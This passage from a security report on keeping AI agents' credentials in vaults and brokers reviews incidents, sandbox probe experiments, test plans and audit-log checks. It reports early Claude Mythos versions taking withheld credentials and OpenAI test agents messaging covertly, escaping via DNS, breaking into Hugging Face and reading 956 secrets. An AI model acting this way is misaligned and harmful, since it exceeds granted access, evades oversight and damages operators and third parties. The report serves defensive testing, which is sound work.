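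Anthropic had tested the first version for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. Security specialists tried to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. But the worst behaviour appeared later, during monitored use, and Anthropic says the test did not put enough pressure on the model in long working sessions. A model's refusal to steal a key on request is therefore poor evidence that it will leave credentials alone when using them would help it finish a task.

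Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. It changed the training several times in response and saw no equally severe behaviour in the final model, though it says the tendency does not appear to be completely absent. It urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

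### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

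Several kinds of credential played a role, and a vault at OpenAI would have affected them differently.

Many research workloads at OpenAI used the same credential for an internal store of software packages. The agents needed it to install programs. From May, agents in separate runs also used it to leave messages for one another in the store, and on 26 June agents used it to gain administrator access to the store. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July.

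Giving each run its own download-only credential would have blocked the messages that agents sent with the shared credential, and it would have linked each request to a run. A broker that attached the shared credential to every request would not have blocked those messages, because agents could misuse the credential without copying it. Removing the shared credential did not end the problem, and on 8 July agents were again exchanging messages through the store and reaching the internet.

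On 10 July an agent found 14 working access tokens of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them to other agents. OpenAI had never held those tokens, so a vault there could not have protected them. Over the next three days the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected production credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging system.

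Hugging Face's programs for processing users' datasets could reach some of those credentials. A program that handles strangers' files should not have access to production secrets, and agent systems need this separation too.

One agent obtained temporary credentials that identified a single Hugging Face machine. It could use them to read information about that machine and its workload, but Hugging Face's systems refused when it tried to read wider listings and stored secrets. Because the agent had the real credentials, only their narrow permissions limited the damage. Those limits did not contain the break-in, because other agents obtained more powerful credentials and read stored secrets.

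On 19 July, agents obtained tokens for the service where OpenAI kept secrets for its research systems. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The agents read 956 secrets, according to both Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and the timeline at the end of OpenAI's report, which places the event at 14:43 UTC. The secrets included master keys for the package store and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring sensors.

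OpenAI's vault was a separate service, but the separation failed because the agents obtained an identity that could list and read the vault's contents in bulk. If each identity had been able to read only the few secrets its job required, the same theft would have exposed far fewer of them.

In another run that day, a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to give itself new administrator access to the package store. After such a theft, the operator has to replace the signing key as well as revoke the stolen tokens, because whoever has the key can make new ones.

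### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had warnings well before it connected its agents to the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event or alert | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message system and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report records none at the time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
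| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of the package store late on 4 July | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
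| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool reported unusual requests concerning identities | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible | It informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly | Shutdown of the models involved continued until 29 July |

The agents read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert on 19 July, and almost three hours before responders began to stop the tests. The alert worked, but nothing cut off the agents' access while people investigated. An operator who suspends an agent's credentials at the first serious alert, before knowing the cause, would lose some work to false alarms but would keep an intruder from using those credentials during the investigation.

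OpenAI says, with hindsight, that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials without knowing who had taken them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and recommended that users replace their access tokens. When OpenAI sent it credentials from the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, so copies of those two no longer worked.

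Independent evidence covers only part of this account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to examine events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the earlier misuse of the shared credential and the reading of the 956 secrets on 19 July. OpenAI says that advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. OpenAI also had good reason to play down the failures that its report admits in detail, so there is little cause to doubt that they happened.

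The incident is a weak guide to how often ordinary agents would behave this way. The test rewarded breaking into software, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so many agents faced problems they could not solve as intended. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its coding product could reduce attacks on surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. Even if that result holds up, a customer whose agent can read a valuable key would still depend on how the model behaves.

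### Which separation was missing

None of these surveys or incidents compares isolated systems with similar ones that lack isolation. Chen and colleagues gave every skill readable keys, Maiti's fleet had no broker, and Anthropic and OpenAI each describe failures in their own systems. Kenney and colleagues did evaluate a vault, but in a controlled test rather than in real use.

In the table, "missing" means that, judging from how the system worked, a separation would probably have changed the outcome. "Irrelevant" means that the credential was outside the operator's control from the start.

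| Observation | Source | Separation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug output puts a key in the model's context | Chen and colleagues | Missing | The script could read the real key; with a placeholder it would have printed the placeholder |
| Published skills contain keys | Chen and colleagues | Irrelevant | The keys were public before any user installed the skill |
| A malicious skill sends away the user's credential file | Chen and colleagues | Missing | The file contained usable credentials |
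| 12 keys in a shell start-up file | Maiti | Missing | The sidecar was only planned |
| Credential files open to every account | Maiti | Missing | The repair kept out other accounts, but the agent's own account could still read the files |
| Early Mythos versions obtain withheld credentials | Anthropic | Missing | Nobody gave the model the credentials, but its code could reach them |
| Agents misuse a credential shared by many runs | OpenAI | Missing | Runs had neither separate identities nor download-only access; hiding the value would not have been enough |
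| Agents use tokens from a public dataset | OpenAI | Irrelevant | The tokens belonged to Hugging Face users and were already exposed |
| Agents collect Hugging Face's production credentials | OpenAI | Missing at Hugging Face | Programs that processed users' files had production secrets within reach |
| Hugging Face refuses further reads with one machine's credentials | OpenAI | Present | Narrow permissions held although the agent had the real credential |
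| Agents read 956 secrets | OpenAI, Axios | Present but insufficient | The store was separate, but agents obtained an identity that could read it in bulk |

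## Tests run from inside the sandbox

Surveys and incident reports show where credentials have leaked, but a tester with access to a sandbox can look for a leak directly. The tester puts a credential in the vault, runs code where the agent's code would run, and tries to reach the credential from there.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, their employer's product, in the company's own account. They ran two experiments in the platform's Python sandbox, each with access to a single connector, which is the vault's record of an outside service and the credential for it. One connector was for FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database of economic statistics, and the other was for GitHub. The researchers set the expected result of each probe in advance.

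They evaluated 16 probes in seven areas. Five concerned attaching the credential to the right host, and one concerned an authorised call. Two each concerned the process environment, file mounts, disclosure to other hosts, whether the calling code could see the credential, and cloud metadata services. All 16 had the expected security outcome. The paper reports these results:

| Probe | Experiment | Result |
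|---|---|---|
| Call to the connector's own host | FRED | Status 400: API key missing |
| Call to the connector's own host | GitHub | Status 200, with the account's identity |
| Environment variables | Both | 20 variables, none with a suspicious name or value |
| The process's own environment file | FRED | Readable, 634 bytes, no credential found |
| 12 common credential files, and mounted secrets | FRED | None present |
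| Headers of a request prepared in the sandbox | GitHub | No "Authorization" line |
| Echo services | Both | All answered, and none returned a credential |
| OpenAI's list of models | Both | Status 401: authentication missing |
| Google and Amazon metadata services | FRED | No answer within 6 seconds |

### What the controls rule out

Without a working network connection, the sandbox could not send a credential anywhere, and the probes for leaks to other hosts would all pass. A positive control, meaning a call that must succeed if the system works, guards against this. Kenney and colleagues used a request for the GitHub page that describes the logged-in user. Its success showed that the vault had attached the credential, because GitHub refuses the request without a login and the code in the sandbox had supplied none. A request for a public repository would have been a poor control, because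 GitHub answers it for anyone.

The positive control would pass even if the vault attached the GitHub token to every request, so the negative controls call services that must not receive it. An echo service returns the request it received, which shows whether a token arrived. OpenAI's API replied that authentication was missing, whereas a GitHub token would normally have produced an invalid-key error.

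The FRED connector failed its positive control because its stored secret was set up to go in the "Authorization" header, but FRED expects the key as a URL parameter. No credential leaked, and the authors scored function separately from security, so this failure does not count against the 16 passes. But it weakens the FRED experiment, because the echo services would have returned the same results if the vault had attached nothing to any request. The evidence that the vault binds a credential to its host therefore comes mainly from the GitHub experiment, which called two echo services and OpenAI.

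A third kind of control tests whether the search can find a credential that is present. The authors searched for suspicious variable names and the prefixes of common token formats, which they admit can miss a credential in an unfamiliar format. They do not report planting a dummy credential in the sandbox to test the search. Li and colleagues describe how easily a test can pass for the wrong reason. In one of their experiments, they searched a container for leftovers of a downloaded page and found none, but two of the agents had used a tool that rejected the request to fetch the page, so there was nothing to find.

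The probes missed two places that matter for isolation. The first is the memory of the calling process. The conclusion that the vault adds the header outside this process rests on the prepared GitHub request, but a modified network library could also add it inside the process just before sending, and only a search of the process's memory would reveal that. The second is the environment files of other processes on the machine, since the probes read only the test process's own.

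Kenney and colleagues say that, besides redirects, they did not test the capture of refreshed OAuth tokens, tools that control a browser, or a connected service that an attacker has taken over. They also did not verify how the vault separates customers, how quickly a rotation takes effect, or whether the audit logs are complete. They did not repeat trials to measure variation, and they note that a metadata request timing out shows only that the service was unreachable during that run.

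The authors also chose the probes for their own employer's product, so an outside tester might have picked harder ones. They did publish the result for the connector that failed. The experiments are good evidence that one GitHub connector worked as designed on one day, and that the most obvious places to look for credentials contained none.

### Three coding agents without isolation

In experiment E13, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a secret is on the same machine as the agent. The experiment covered the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. It is grouped with experiments on what an agent's tasks and sub-agents inherit, but its credential test concerns a separate process on the same machine. Linux keeps each process's starting environment variables in a file that other processes under the same user account can normally read.

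The researchers started every run in a new container with no route to the internet, and put a secret in the environment of another process there. They used two kinds of run:

- In scripted runs, a script took the model's place and issued the agent's own tool calls. This shows whether the harness blocks the read, whatever a model would choose to do.
- In real-model runs, the researchers asked a model to read the secret, five times for each agent. All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol.

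None of the three harnesses blocked the scripted read. In the real-model runs, the agent revealed the secret in 9 of 15:

| Agent | Scripted read | Runs in which the model revealed the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Succeeded | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Code | Succeeded | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI | Succeeded | 0 of 5 |

Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret before printing it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than the harness. But the model was the same each time, so the instructions and tools that each product gave it probably also contributed, as the researchers suggest for another of their experiments. Nothing in Gemini CLI stopped the agent from reading the secret, so a different prompt or model could have exposed it.

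If an operator starts the harness with an API key in an environment variable, a command run under the same account can normally read the key from the environment variables the harness started with. This is true even if the harness removes the key from the environment of each command it runs. The researchers avoided this in their set-up by keeping the key for the model in a relay outside the container.

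E13 and the Corvic experiments do not form a controlled comparison because they used different products and probes. Li and colleagues also asked for the secret openly, so their results do not show how often an outsider's attack would succeed. Neither team ran a direct comparison, which would use the same probes in the same sandbox, once with the credential in a variable and once with it in a vault.

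### A second broker and its faults

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes another broker that its developer tested. Each agent job runs in its own virtual machine with no network card, and a proxy on the host replaces a placeholder with the real secret in one header, for one list of hosts. The system passed all 13 scripted checks on 26 October 2026. In one, a test server received the real value while the virtual machine held only the placeholder. In others, the proxy blocked the placeholder in a different header and refused a request to the cloud metadata address.

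Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program many machine-generated inputs that are unusual or malformed. It found nine faults, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh says all nine are now fixed. In the most serious, the proxy put the real secret into a request that had passed the host check but contained a full web address for a different host. A server that routed traffic by that address could then have sent the secret to the other host, while the log showed only the permitted one.

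Two other faults affected the masking of secrets in responses. The proxy didn't mask the body of a response with a status code below 100, which no normal server sends. Masking could also leave part of a secret visible if the response arrived in pieces and one secret's value contained another's. The scripted leak check tries one wrong header, so it would have missed all three faults.

### A test plan

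The following plan uses a canary credential, which has no legitimate purpose outside the test. The tester stores it in the vault and binds it to a test server they control. Ghosh used such a server for the positive control. The test server shows exactly what the broker sent and can return redirects and errors on demand.

| Claim | Probe | Expected result | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
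| The broker attaches the credential | Call the test server with the placeholder | The server receives the canary | Whether logins to other services work |
| The search can find a leak | Plant a second canary in a variable, a file and a tool's output | The search finds every copy | Whether it recognises forms that nobody planted |
| The sandbox holds no raw credential | Search files, Git settings, memory and the variables of all readable processes | Only the placeholder | Other places, and later sessions |
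| The sandbox cannot read the vault | Ask for the stored value under the sandbox's identity | The vault refuses and logs the attempt | Whether the sandbox can obtain another identity |
| The harness cannot read the vault | Ask for the stored value under the harness's identity | The vault refuses and logs the attempt | Whether an attacker in the harness can misuse the broker |
| The sandbox has no cloud identity | Request credentials from the metadata service | No credentials | Whether this holds after a network change |
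| No route avoids the broker | Connect directly over IPv4 and IPv6, and look up a name in the tester's own domain | Nothing reaches the tester | Routes through hosts that the policy allows |
| The credential goes only to its own host | Send the placeholder to a second server, to similar host names and in the wrong header | Only the right host ever receives the canary | Malformed requests that nobody tried |
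| Redirects do not carry it away | Have the test server redirect to the second server | The second server receives at most the placeholder | A service that forwards the credential itself |
| Responses do not return it | Have the test server repeat the credential in a normal reply and in an error | The broker masks it or blocks the reply | Encodings that nobody tried |
| Records contain no copy | Search context, files, logs and crash reports for the canary | No match outside the vault | Systems that the search does not cover |
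| No other program uses a copy | Replace the credential and revoke the old value | Only the new value reaches the service | Copies that no program uses |

As a separate positive control for the vault reads, the tester should make the same request under the broker's identity and confirm that it succeeds. Otherwise, a mistyped secret name or a vault outage could look like a refusal. The test requests should also come from inside the running sandbox and harness, with the identities the platform actually gave them, because the policy file would not show that an engineer had attached a broader role to the sandbox.

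The plan includes the name lookup because of an incident that Ghosh cites. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its research agents had reached an outside chatbot from a training sandbox by hiding traffic in DNS queries, the requests that turn host names into addresses. The network filter did not cover those queries.

Someone outside the sandbox should judge the results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training environment where agents have administrator access to their sandbox and can replace the programs that a check relies on, such as the one that searches for files. Comparing the programs' fingerprints does not help if the program that computes them is in the same sandbox. A test of whether the vault works can start from a new sandbox, but a check after an agent has worked in a sandbox should use a copy of that sandbox's disk on another machine.

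A tool's own report can also be wrong. Li and colleagues describe a run in which a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent's harness had refused. With a test server, the tester can rely on what the server received instead of the tool's report.

### Searching for the canary

Canary credentials are honeytokens, bait data that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising honeytokens in four categories: fake accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. In a test, the tester searches for the canaries. Operators can also set alerts on canaries in production.

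The canary value should work only on the test server. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) replaced every credential that its attacks might read with a synthetic value at a fixed path, so a successful attack exposed no live credentials. If a leak test reuses the same value, however, a copy from an old run looks the same as a new leak. A vault test therefore needs a new canary for each session, much as Chen and colleagues gave each skill its own marker.

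The search then takes these steps:

1. The tester stores a new canary in the vault and starts a session that can use it. Nobody writes the value into the sandbox.
2. The agent does some ordinary work through the broker, including calls that fail, time out and return redirects.
3. The tester forces the harness and the broker to crash, at least once while the broker is handling a request.
4. After the session, the tester searches everything it left behind: the text the harness sent to the model, the session log, the sandbox's disk and snapshots, the logs of the harness and broker, and all crash reports.

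A crash can expose a credential because the broker holds it decrypted in memory during a request. Some systems save a program's memory to a file, called a memory dump, when the program crashes, and may then upload the file to an error-reporting service. Engineers who aren't allowed to read the vault can often read those reports. The operator should turn off memory dumps for the broker or protect them as strictly as the vault.

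The search should cover encoded forms of the canary as well as its plain text. Ghosh's proxy also looks for secrets in percent-encoded, JSON-escaped, hexadecimal and Base64 form, and a tester can use the same list. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, so the same token looks different depending on the length of the text before it, and the search needs a version for each of the three possible positions. It should also look for long fragments of the canary, since a log may cut off a line in the middle of a token. The search program must not print the canary into a log that it will search later.

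The session transcript is the most likely place for a copy to last. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, a page that an agent had fetched through the shell was still in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. They also found that deleting an agent's notes did not remove the text from the transcript.

Finding no canary shows that this session left no copy in the places searched. It is weaker evidence that no copy remains in memory. In E13, ordinary inspection found no leftover data after a task ended, but the researchers did not examine physical memory.

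### Replacing a credential to find copies

A search covers only the places the tester thought of. Rotating the credential can reveal a copy elsewhere, because a program that still uses the old value will fail to log in.

The tester first confirms that a call through the broker works with the credential's current value. An administrator then enters a new value in the vault, and the tester sets the test server to reject the old one. The next call through the broker should arrive with the new value. Any later attempt with the old value comes from a program that kept a copy, perhaps a script with its own configuration file or a build system set up before the vault existed. The server's log records the time and source address of each attempt.

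The tester has to know how quickly the vault is meant to pass on changes. If new values reach only new sessions, as with OpenAI's sandbox credentials, failures in an old session are not evidence of a hidden copy. The test should therefore also record how long the old value stays in use after the change, and run long enough to include weekly and monthly jobs, which may be the only ones that use a forgotten copy.

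With a real service, the issuer has to revoke the old token, and the issuer's log may not show who tried to use it afterwards. The operator can still see which programs stop working, and it is better to find this out with a test account than on a production system.

Rotating a credential does not reveal copies that nobody uses, such as a token in an old backup or log. Revoking the old value makes those copies harmless, but the next value could end up in the same place. The canary search can find some of these places.

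### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that a system leaks in a fraction *p* of cases, and a tester draws *n* cases independently and at random. The chance of seeing no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

n = 16:    p = 0.171, about 17 per cent
n = 300:   p = 0.010, about 1 per cent
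```

For large *n* the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*, so a bound of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A bound of 1 per cent may not be reassuring, because an operator whose agents run 10,000 tasks a month could still have up to 100 leaks a month.

A few runs are weak evidence of how often an agent reveals a secret. Li and colleagues calculate that when something happens in five out of five runs, the 95 per cent interval for its true rate extends down to 57 per cent. By the same calculation, Gemini CLI's agent, which revealed the secret in none of five runs, might do so up to 43 per cent of the time.

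The Corvic experiments do not establish an upper limit of 17 per cent on the vault's failure rate. Kenney and colleagues say that no confidence interval is meaningful for their design. The formula for this limit assumes that cases are drawn at random from a population, but they wrote the 16 probes themselves. Adding another 284 easy probes would lower the calculated limit to 1 per cent without making the vault any safer.

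The probes are also not independent. If a single network rule blocks both metadata services, the two passes count as one result. Running the same probe 300 times has a similar problem, since a firewall rule that blocks an address will keep blocking it until somebody changes the rule.

The bound does make sense for a random sample of real work. An operator could draw 300 tasks from last month's records, rerun each in a new sandbox with its own canary, and search for leaks. If there were none, a leak rate of 1 per cent or more would be unlikely for tasks of that kind. The test could still miss rare behaviour, since a leak that happens once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in 300.

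The bound does not cover an attacker, because an attacker does not pick requests at random. The fault that put Ghosh's real secret into a request for another site occurred only when the address was written in an unusual form. Ordinary traffic might never include such an address, but an attacker who knew of the fault could use one every time.

### A fixed list and a model that searches freely

A fixed list of probes takes little effort to run and gives the same results until something changes, so a new failure can be traced to whatever changed since the last run. But it tests only routes that someone has already thought of, and each probe usually tests one step. A capable model can notice that a file names an internal server, try that server, and use what it finds there for the next attempt.

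A fixed probe can miss a route that a real model uses, and Li and colleagues found a small example in Gemini CLI. A probe of its file tool would record a pass, because the tool refuses to write outside the permitted folder. But with a real model, the agent wrote a file outside the folder through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

The evidence on vaults does not yet include a test in which an agent searches freely. According to Ghosh, no study has put a capable agent in the system and told it to get out. Kenney and colleagues used a fixed set of probes and recommend independent penetration testing as a next step. The OpenAI agents that read 956 secrets in July 2026 were searching freely, but that was an accident in a system with many other weaknesses.

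An operator could run a search test by giving a strong model a shell in the sandbox, a description of the broker, and the task of getting the canary out of the vault. A second version should not mention the canary and should instead set a task that needs a login the agent does not have, because early versions of Claude Mythos refused to steal keys on request but took withheld credentials when these helped with a task. Both versions should run on separate machines that cannot reach production credentials, since the model may get further than the tester expected.

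A successful run proves that a route exists, and the tester can add that route to the fixed list. If 300 independent runs all fail, the upper bound of about 1 per cent on the success rate applies only to that model, prompt and time limit. The next model may be better at searching, and an attacker can spend more time. Anderson's objection to attack exercises applies here too, so the operator also needs a broker small enough for people to analyse.

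### When to repeat the tests

The quickest probes can run whenever a sandbox starts. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that tries to break its own restrictions at start-up and does not start if any attempt succeeds. Reading variables and requesting the metadata address takes seconds, so these probes add little delay. They have to run before the agent does, because otherwise the agent could tamper with them.

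The fixed list of tests should run again after any change to the sandbox image, the harness, the broker, the network rules or an identity's permissions. Ghosh's 13 checks take less than half a minute and run after every code change, and the fuzzing runs every night. A new connector needs at least the positive control and the test with a second server, because the FRED connector failed in the same vault where the GitHub one worked.

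A new model does not change the broker, so the fixed probes should give the same results as before. The tests to repeat are the search test and the sample of real tasks, because a different model may search places that the previous one did not.

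## Logs and recurring audit checks

A test from inside the sandbox covers only the day someone runs it. Between tests, an operator relies on the records that the vault, the broker and the other parts of the system write during ordinary work. These records can confirm that the vault released a credential to a particular program, or that the broker sent a particular request. If the vault's log shows that a sandbox read a secret, the isolation has failed, but the lack of such an entry doesn't prove that the isolation held, because the sandbox may have got the secret by a route that the log doesn't cover.

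### The five logs

Following a credential from the vault to the outside service takes five logs.

| Log | Who writes it | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vault access | The vault | Time, request identifier, caller's identity and address, credential and version, operation, outcome |
| Broker requests | The broker | Time, request identifier, session, customer, credential, decision and the rule behind it, method, host, path, whether the credential came from a cache, the vault's and the service's identifiers |
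| Outbound network traffic | The firewall or proxy outside the sandbox | Time, sandbox, destination name, address and port, bytes sent, whether the connection went through |
| Agent session | The harness, in a store outside the sandbox | Time, session, user, model and harness versions, every tool call and result, every approval |
| Use at the service | The outside service | Time, request identifier, account and token, action, object, source address, outcome |

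No log field should hold a raw credential. A record number and version are enough to show which credential the broker used. The logs should include refused requests, because a refused vault read may be the earliest sign that something in a sandbox is looking for secrets.

Pinney (2016), in *How to read the audit log in the syslog (hmac-sha256)*, posted a real log entry from HashiCorp's Vault. It gives the time, the operation (a read), the path of the secret, the caller's two policies, the source address and a request identifier. The caller's login token appears only as a hash. The caller's name is a string that seems to combine a hardware address with a time, so an auditor could not tell from this entry which program made the request. The entry covers only the request, and the auditor would need the response to know whether Vault returned the secret. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*,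 Vault logs both, and the identifier links them.

The service's record is useful only if it distinguishes the agent from everyone else. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a common pattern in which people let agents log in as them. The service then records the agent's actions as the person's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. If the service can issue a separate token for each session, the token number in the service's record also identifies the session.

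### A request identifier that joins the logs

The broker should create an identifier for every attempt to call a service and pass it to the vault and the service if they accept one. If they assign their own identifiers, the broker can copy these from their responses into its log entry, which then links all three records. One shell command can send hundreds of requests, so the auditor has to match them to the command in the session log by session and time, which is less exact.

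Code in the sandbox must not be able to choose the identifier. If the broker accepted one from a request header, hostile code could reuse the identifier of an earlier, legitimate request, and the two uses would look like one. Each retry also needs its own log entry, or the service will record two uses and the broker only one.

Sometimes a connection fails after the service has acted but before its identifier reaches the broker, and some services record no identifier. In either case, the auditor has to match entries by credential, action, object and time. The auditor must also match each broker entry to only one use. Otherwise, a thief's request could go unnoticed because it matches the same entry as a similar legitimate request sent a few seconds earlier.

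### Searching a log for a secret it does not store

Suppose an engineer finds a working GitHub token in a crash report and wants to know which programs got it from the vault. A log of raw tokens would answer the question, but anyone who could read the log could use the tokens. HashiCorp's Vault logs a keyed hash of most text values instead:

```
value in the log = HMAC-SHA256(key of this log, credential)
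```

Each hash is made with a key, which HashiCorp calls a salt. The same credential always gives the same hash in the same log, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the credential. If the hashes were made without a key, someone who copied the log could hash millions of likely passwords and look for matches.

To search a log for a value, the auditor gives the value to Vault and looks for the hash that Vault returns. In HashiCorp's *Calculating hash with sys audit hash endpoint in HCP Vault*, the text "unsupported path" produces a hash that begins with 42f2ffe8. For the token in the crash report, matching entries would show which identities had received it. The hash depends on the log, as HashiCorp's *How to Determine Hashed Values in Audit Logs* explains, so an auditor with two logs may need two hashes.

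The method has several gaps:

- Vault hashes each text value as a whole. A token inside a longer value, such as a complete "Authorization" line, has a different hash, so the auditor should search for that form too.
- Numbers and true-or-false values appear in plain text. HashiCorp advises sending sensitive numbers as text.
- Administrators can exempt fields from hashing. The setting log_raw=true, described in HashiCorp's *Vault Audit Log 3 methods to un Hash*, turns hashing off for the whole log.
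- Anyone who can ask Vault for a hash can test guesses, so few people should have that permission.

The search itself probably leaves a match, because Vault logs the auditor's request too. The auditor should ignore entries for the hashing function.

### Five conditions

The logs should meet these conditions every day:

1. No sandbox or harness identity has successfully read a secret from the vault.
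2. Every successful read has the broker's identity and matches a broker request that the policy allowed, for the same credential. If the broker took a credential from its cache, its entry points to an earlier read that is within the cache's time limit.
3. Every use in the outside service's record matches one attempt in the broker's log, and no two uses match the same attempt.
4. Nobody has used a canary credential, except in a scheduled test.
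5. Every change to the access policy matches an approved change. The policy at the end of the day is the policy at the start plus those changes.

Matching vault reads to requests in the broker's log catches a theft that the identity check would miss. If a script in the sandbox obtains the broker's cloud identity from the metadata service, its reads appear under the broker's identity but have no matching requests. Comparing the policy at the start and end of the day can also reveal a change that was never logged.

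Some legitimate reads are not triggered by an agent request, such as when the broker renews an OAuth token or a person uses emergency access. The auditor should match these reads to the renewal schedule or the emergency access approval. Excluding the identities that make them from the check would hide any misuse of those identities.

An alert should go out immediately when the wrong identity reads a secret or a canary is used, since OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets within three hours of an alert. The other checks can run once a day, after all the logs have arrived.

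### Two of the checks as queries

The first query finds vault reads that have no matching broker request. It relies on the broker's log having one row per attempt, with each row containing the identifier of the vault read that supplied the credential.

```
SELECT v.time, v.request_id, v.identity, v.credential_id
FROM vault_log v
WHERE v.operation = 'read'
  AND v.outcome = 'success'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
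    SELECT 1 FROM broker_log b
    WHERE b.vault_request_id = v.request_id
      AND b.credential_id = v.credential_id
      AND b.decision = 'allow'
      AND b.from_cache = FALSE
      AND v.identity = 'broker')
```

The condition on "from_cache" requires each read to match the request that caused it, so a later request that reused the cached credential doesn't count. A second, similar query should check that every cached use points to a recent enough read.

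To find uses at the service that did not come from the broker, the auditor can run:

```
SELECT s.time, s.request_id, s.source_address, s.action
FROM service_log s
WHERE s.credential_id IN
      (SELECT credential_id FROM vault_inventory)
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM broker_log b
    WHERE b.service_request_id = s.request_id
      AND b.credential_id = s.credential_id
      AND b.decision = 'allow')
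```

The inventory must include old versions of each credential, because an administrator may have replaced a stolen token in the vault but never revoked it at the service.

### An illustrative day

On a hypothetical day, agents send 1,000 authenticated requests to GitHub through the broker in 35 sessions. The vault's log shows 140 successful reads, and GitHub's record shows 1,003 uses.

The number of reads is lower because the broker keeps each session's credential in memory for five minutes to reduce calls to the vault. This relaxes the rule that the broker may hold a raw value only for the length of a request. A session busy for 20 minutes needs about four reads, so 35 such sessions need about 140. The other 860 requests used a cached copy. If the vault had logged 700 reads, the operator would need an explanation, such as a broker that kept restarting or another program using the broker's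 identity.

The auditor should not simply subtract 1,000 from 1,003. If ten of the broker's requests had never reached GitHub, the same totals would conceal 13 unmatched uses. Suppose the query shows that each of the 1,000 requests matches one use, which leaves these three:

| Time (UTC) | Action | Source address | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00:01 | Read an issue | The broker's | The broker logged the request at 23:59:59 the day before |
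| 03:12:40 | List private repositories | Unknown | None yet |
| 14:07:12 | Comment on an issue | The broker's | The broker's network library sent the request twice after a timeout |

The auditor can sort credential uses that have no matching broker entry most quickly by source address, provided that no other program shares the broker's outbound address. If a use came from the broker's address, the auditor checks whether the broker entry falls just outside the day being audited, whether the request was repeated, or whether a crash lost the entry. A repeated request to post a comment should leave a duplicate on the issue, and the outbound traffic log may show the extra connection. If the library's automatic retries caused the repeat, the operator can turn them off.

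The request from the unknown address needs a faster response:

1. The operator revokes the token at GitHub and then stores a new one in the vault.
2. The auditor lists everything the old token did from that address, including on earlier days.
3. A keyed-hash search of the vault's log shows which identities received the token.
4. The auditor searches session logs, sandbox snapshots and crash reports for a copy, and asks who had the token before it went into the vault.

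The cause may be a build script that predates the vault. Until someone finds that script, the operator should assume that the token was stolen. The operator shouldn't treat any percentage of unmatched uses as acceptable, even 0.3 per cent (three in 1,003), because a thief may need only one request.

Matching log entries cannot detect harmful use of a credential through the broker, because the read, the request and the use all match. Detecting harmful use requires comparing the session log with what the user asked for.

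### Canary alerts

An operator can place canaries where an agent or an intruder might look for credentials. Each location tells the operator something different:

- A canary in a sandbox file or environment variable shows that something in the sandbox found a credential and tried it. The operator needs a server, or a service account without permissions, that records each attempt.
- A canary in the vault that no connector uses shows that someone is reading secrets without a task that needs them. Any successful read of it should raise an alert.
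- A canary bound to a test server, like the one in the test plan, should reach that server only through the broker. If it arrives from another address, a copy has escaped from the vault or the broker.

The outbound proxy can also search the traffic it decrypts for the canary's value, which may catch an attempt to send the canary out before anyone uses it.

It is less serious for a planted canary credential to appear in a session log than for an agent to try using it. An agent that lists its environment variables for an ordinary reason will copy the canary into the log, and the operator may only need to note it. If the agent then tries the canary at a service, the broker should suspend the session's access while someone investigates.

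Scheduled tests should use different canaries from those that raise real alerts. Otherwise, staff may get used to dismissing alerts as tests.

### What the logs miss

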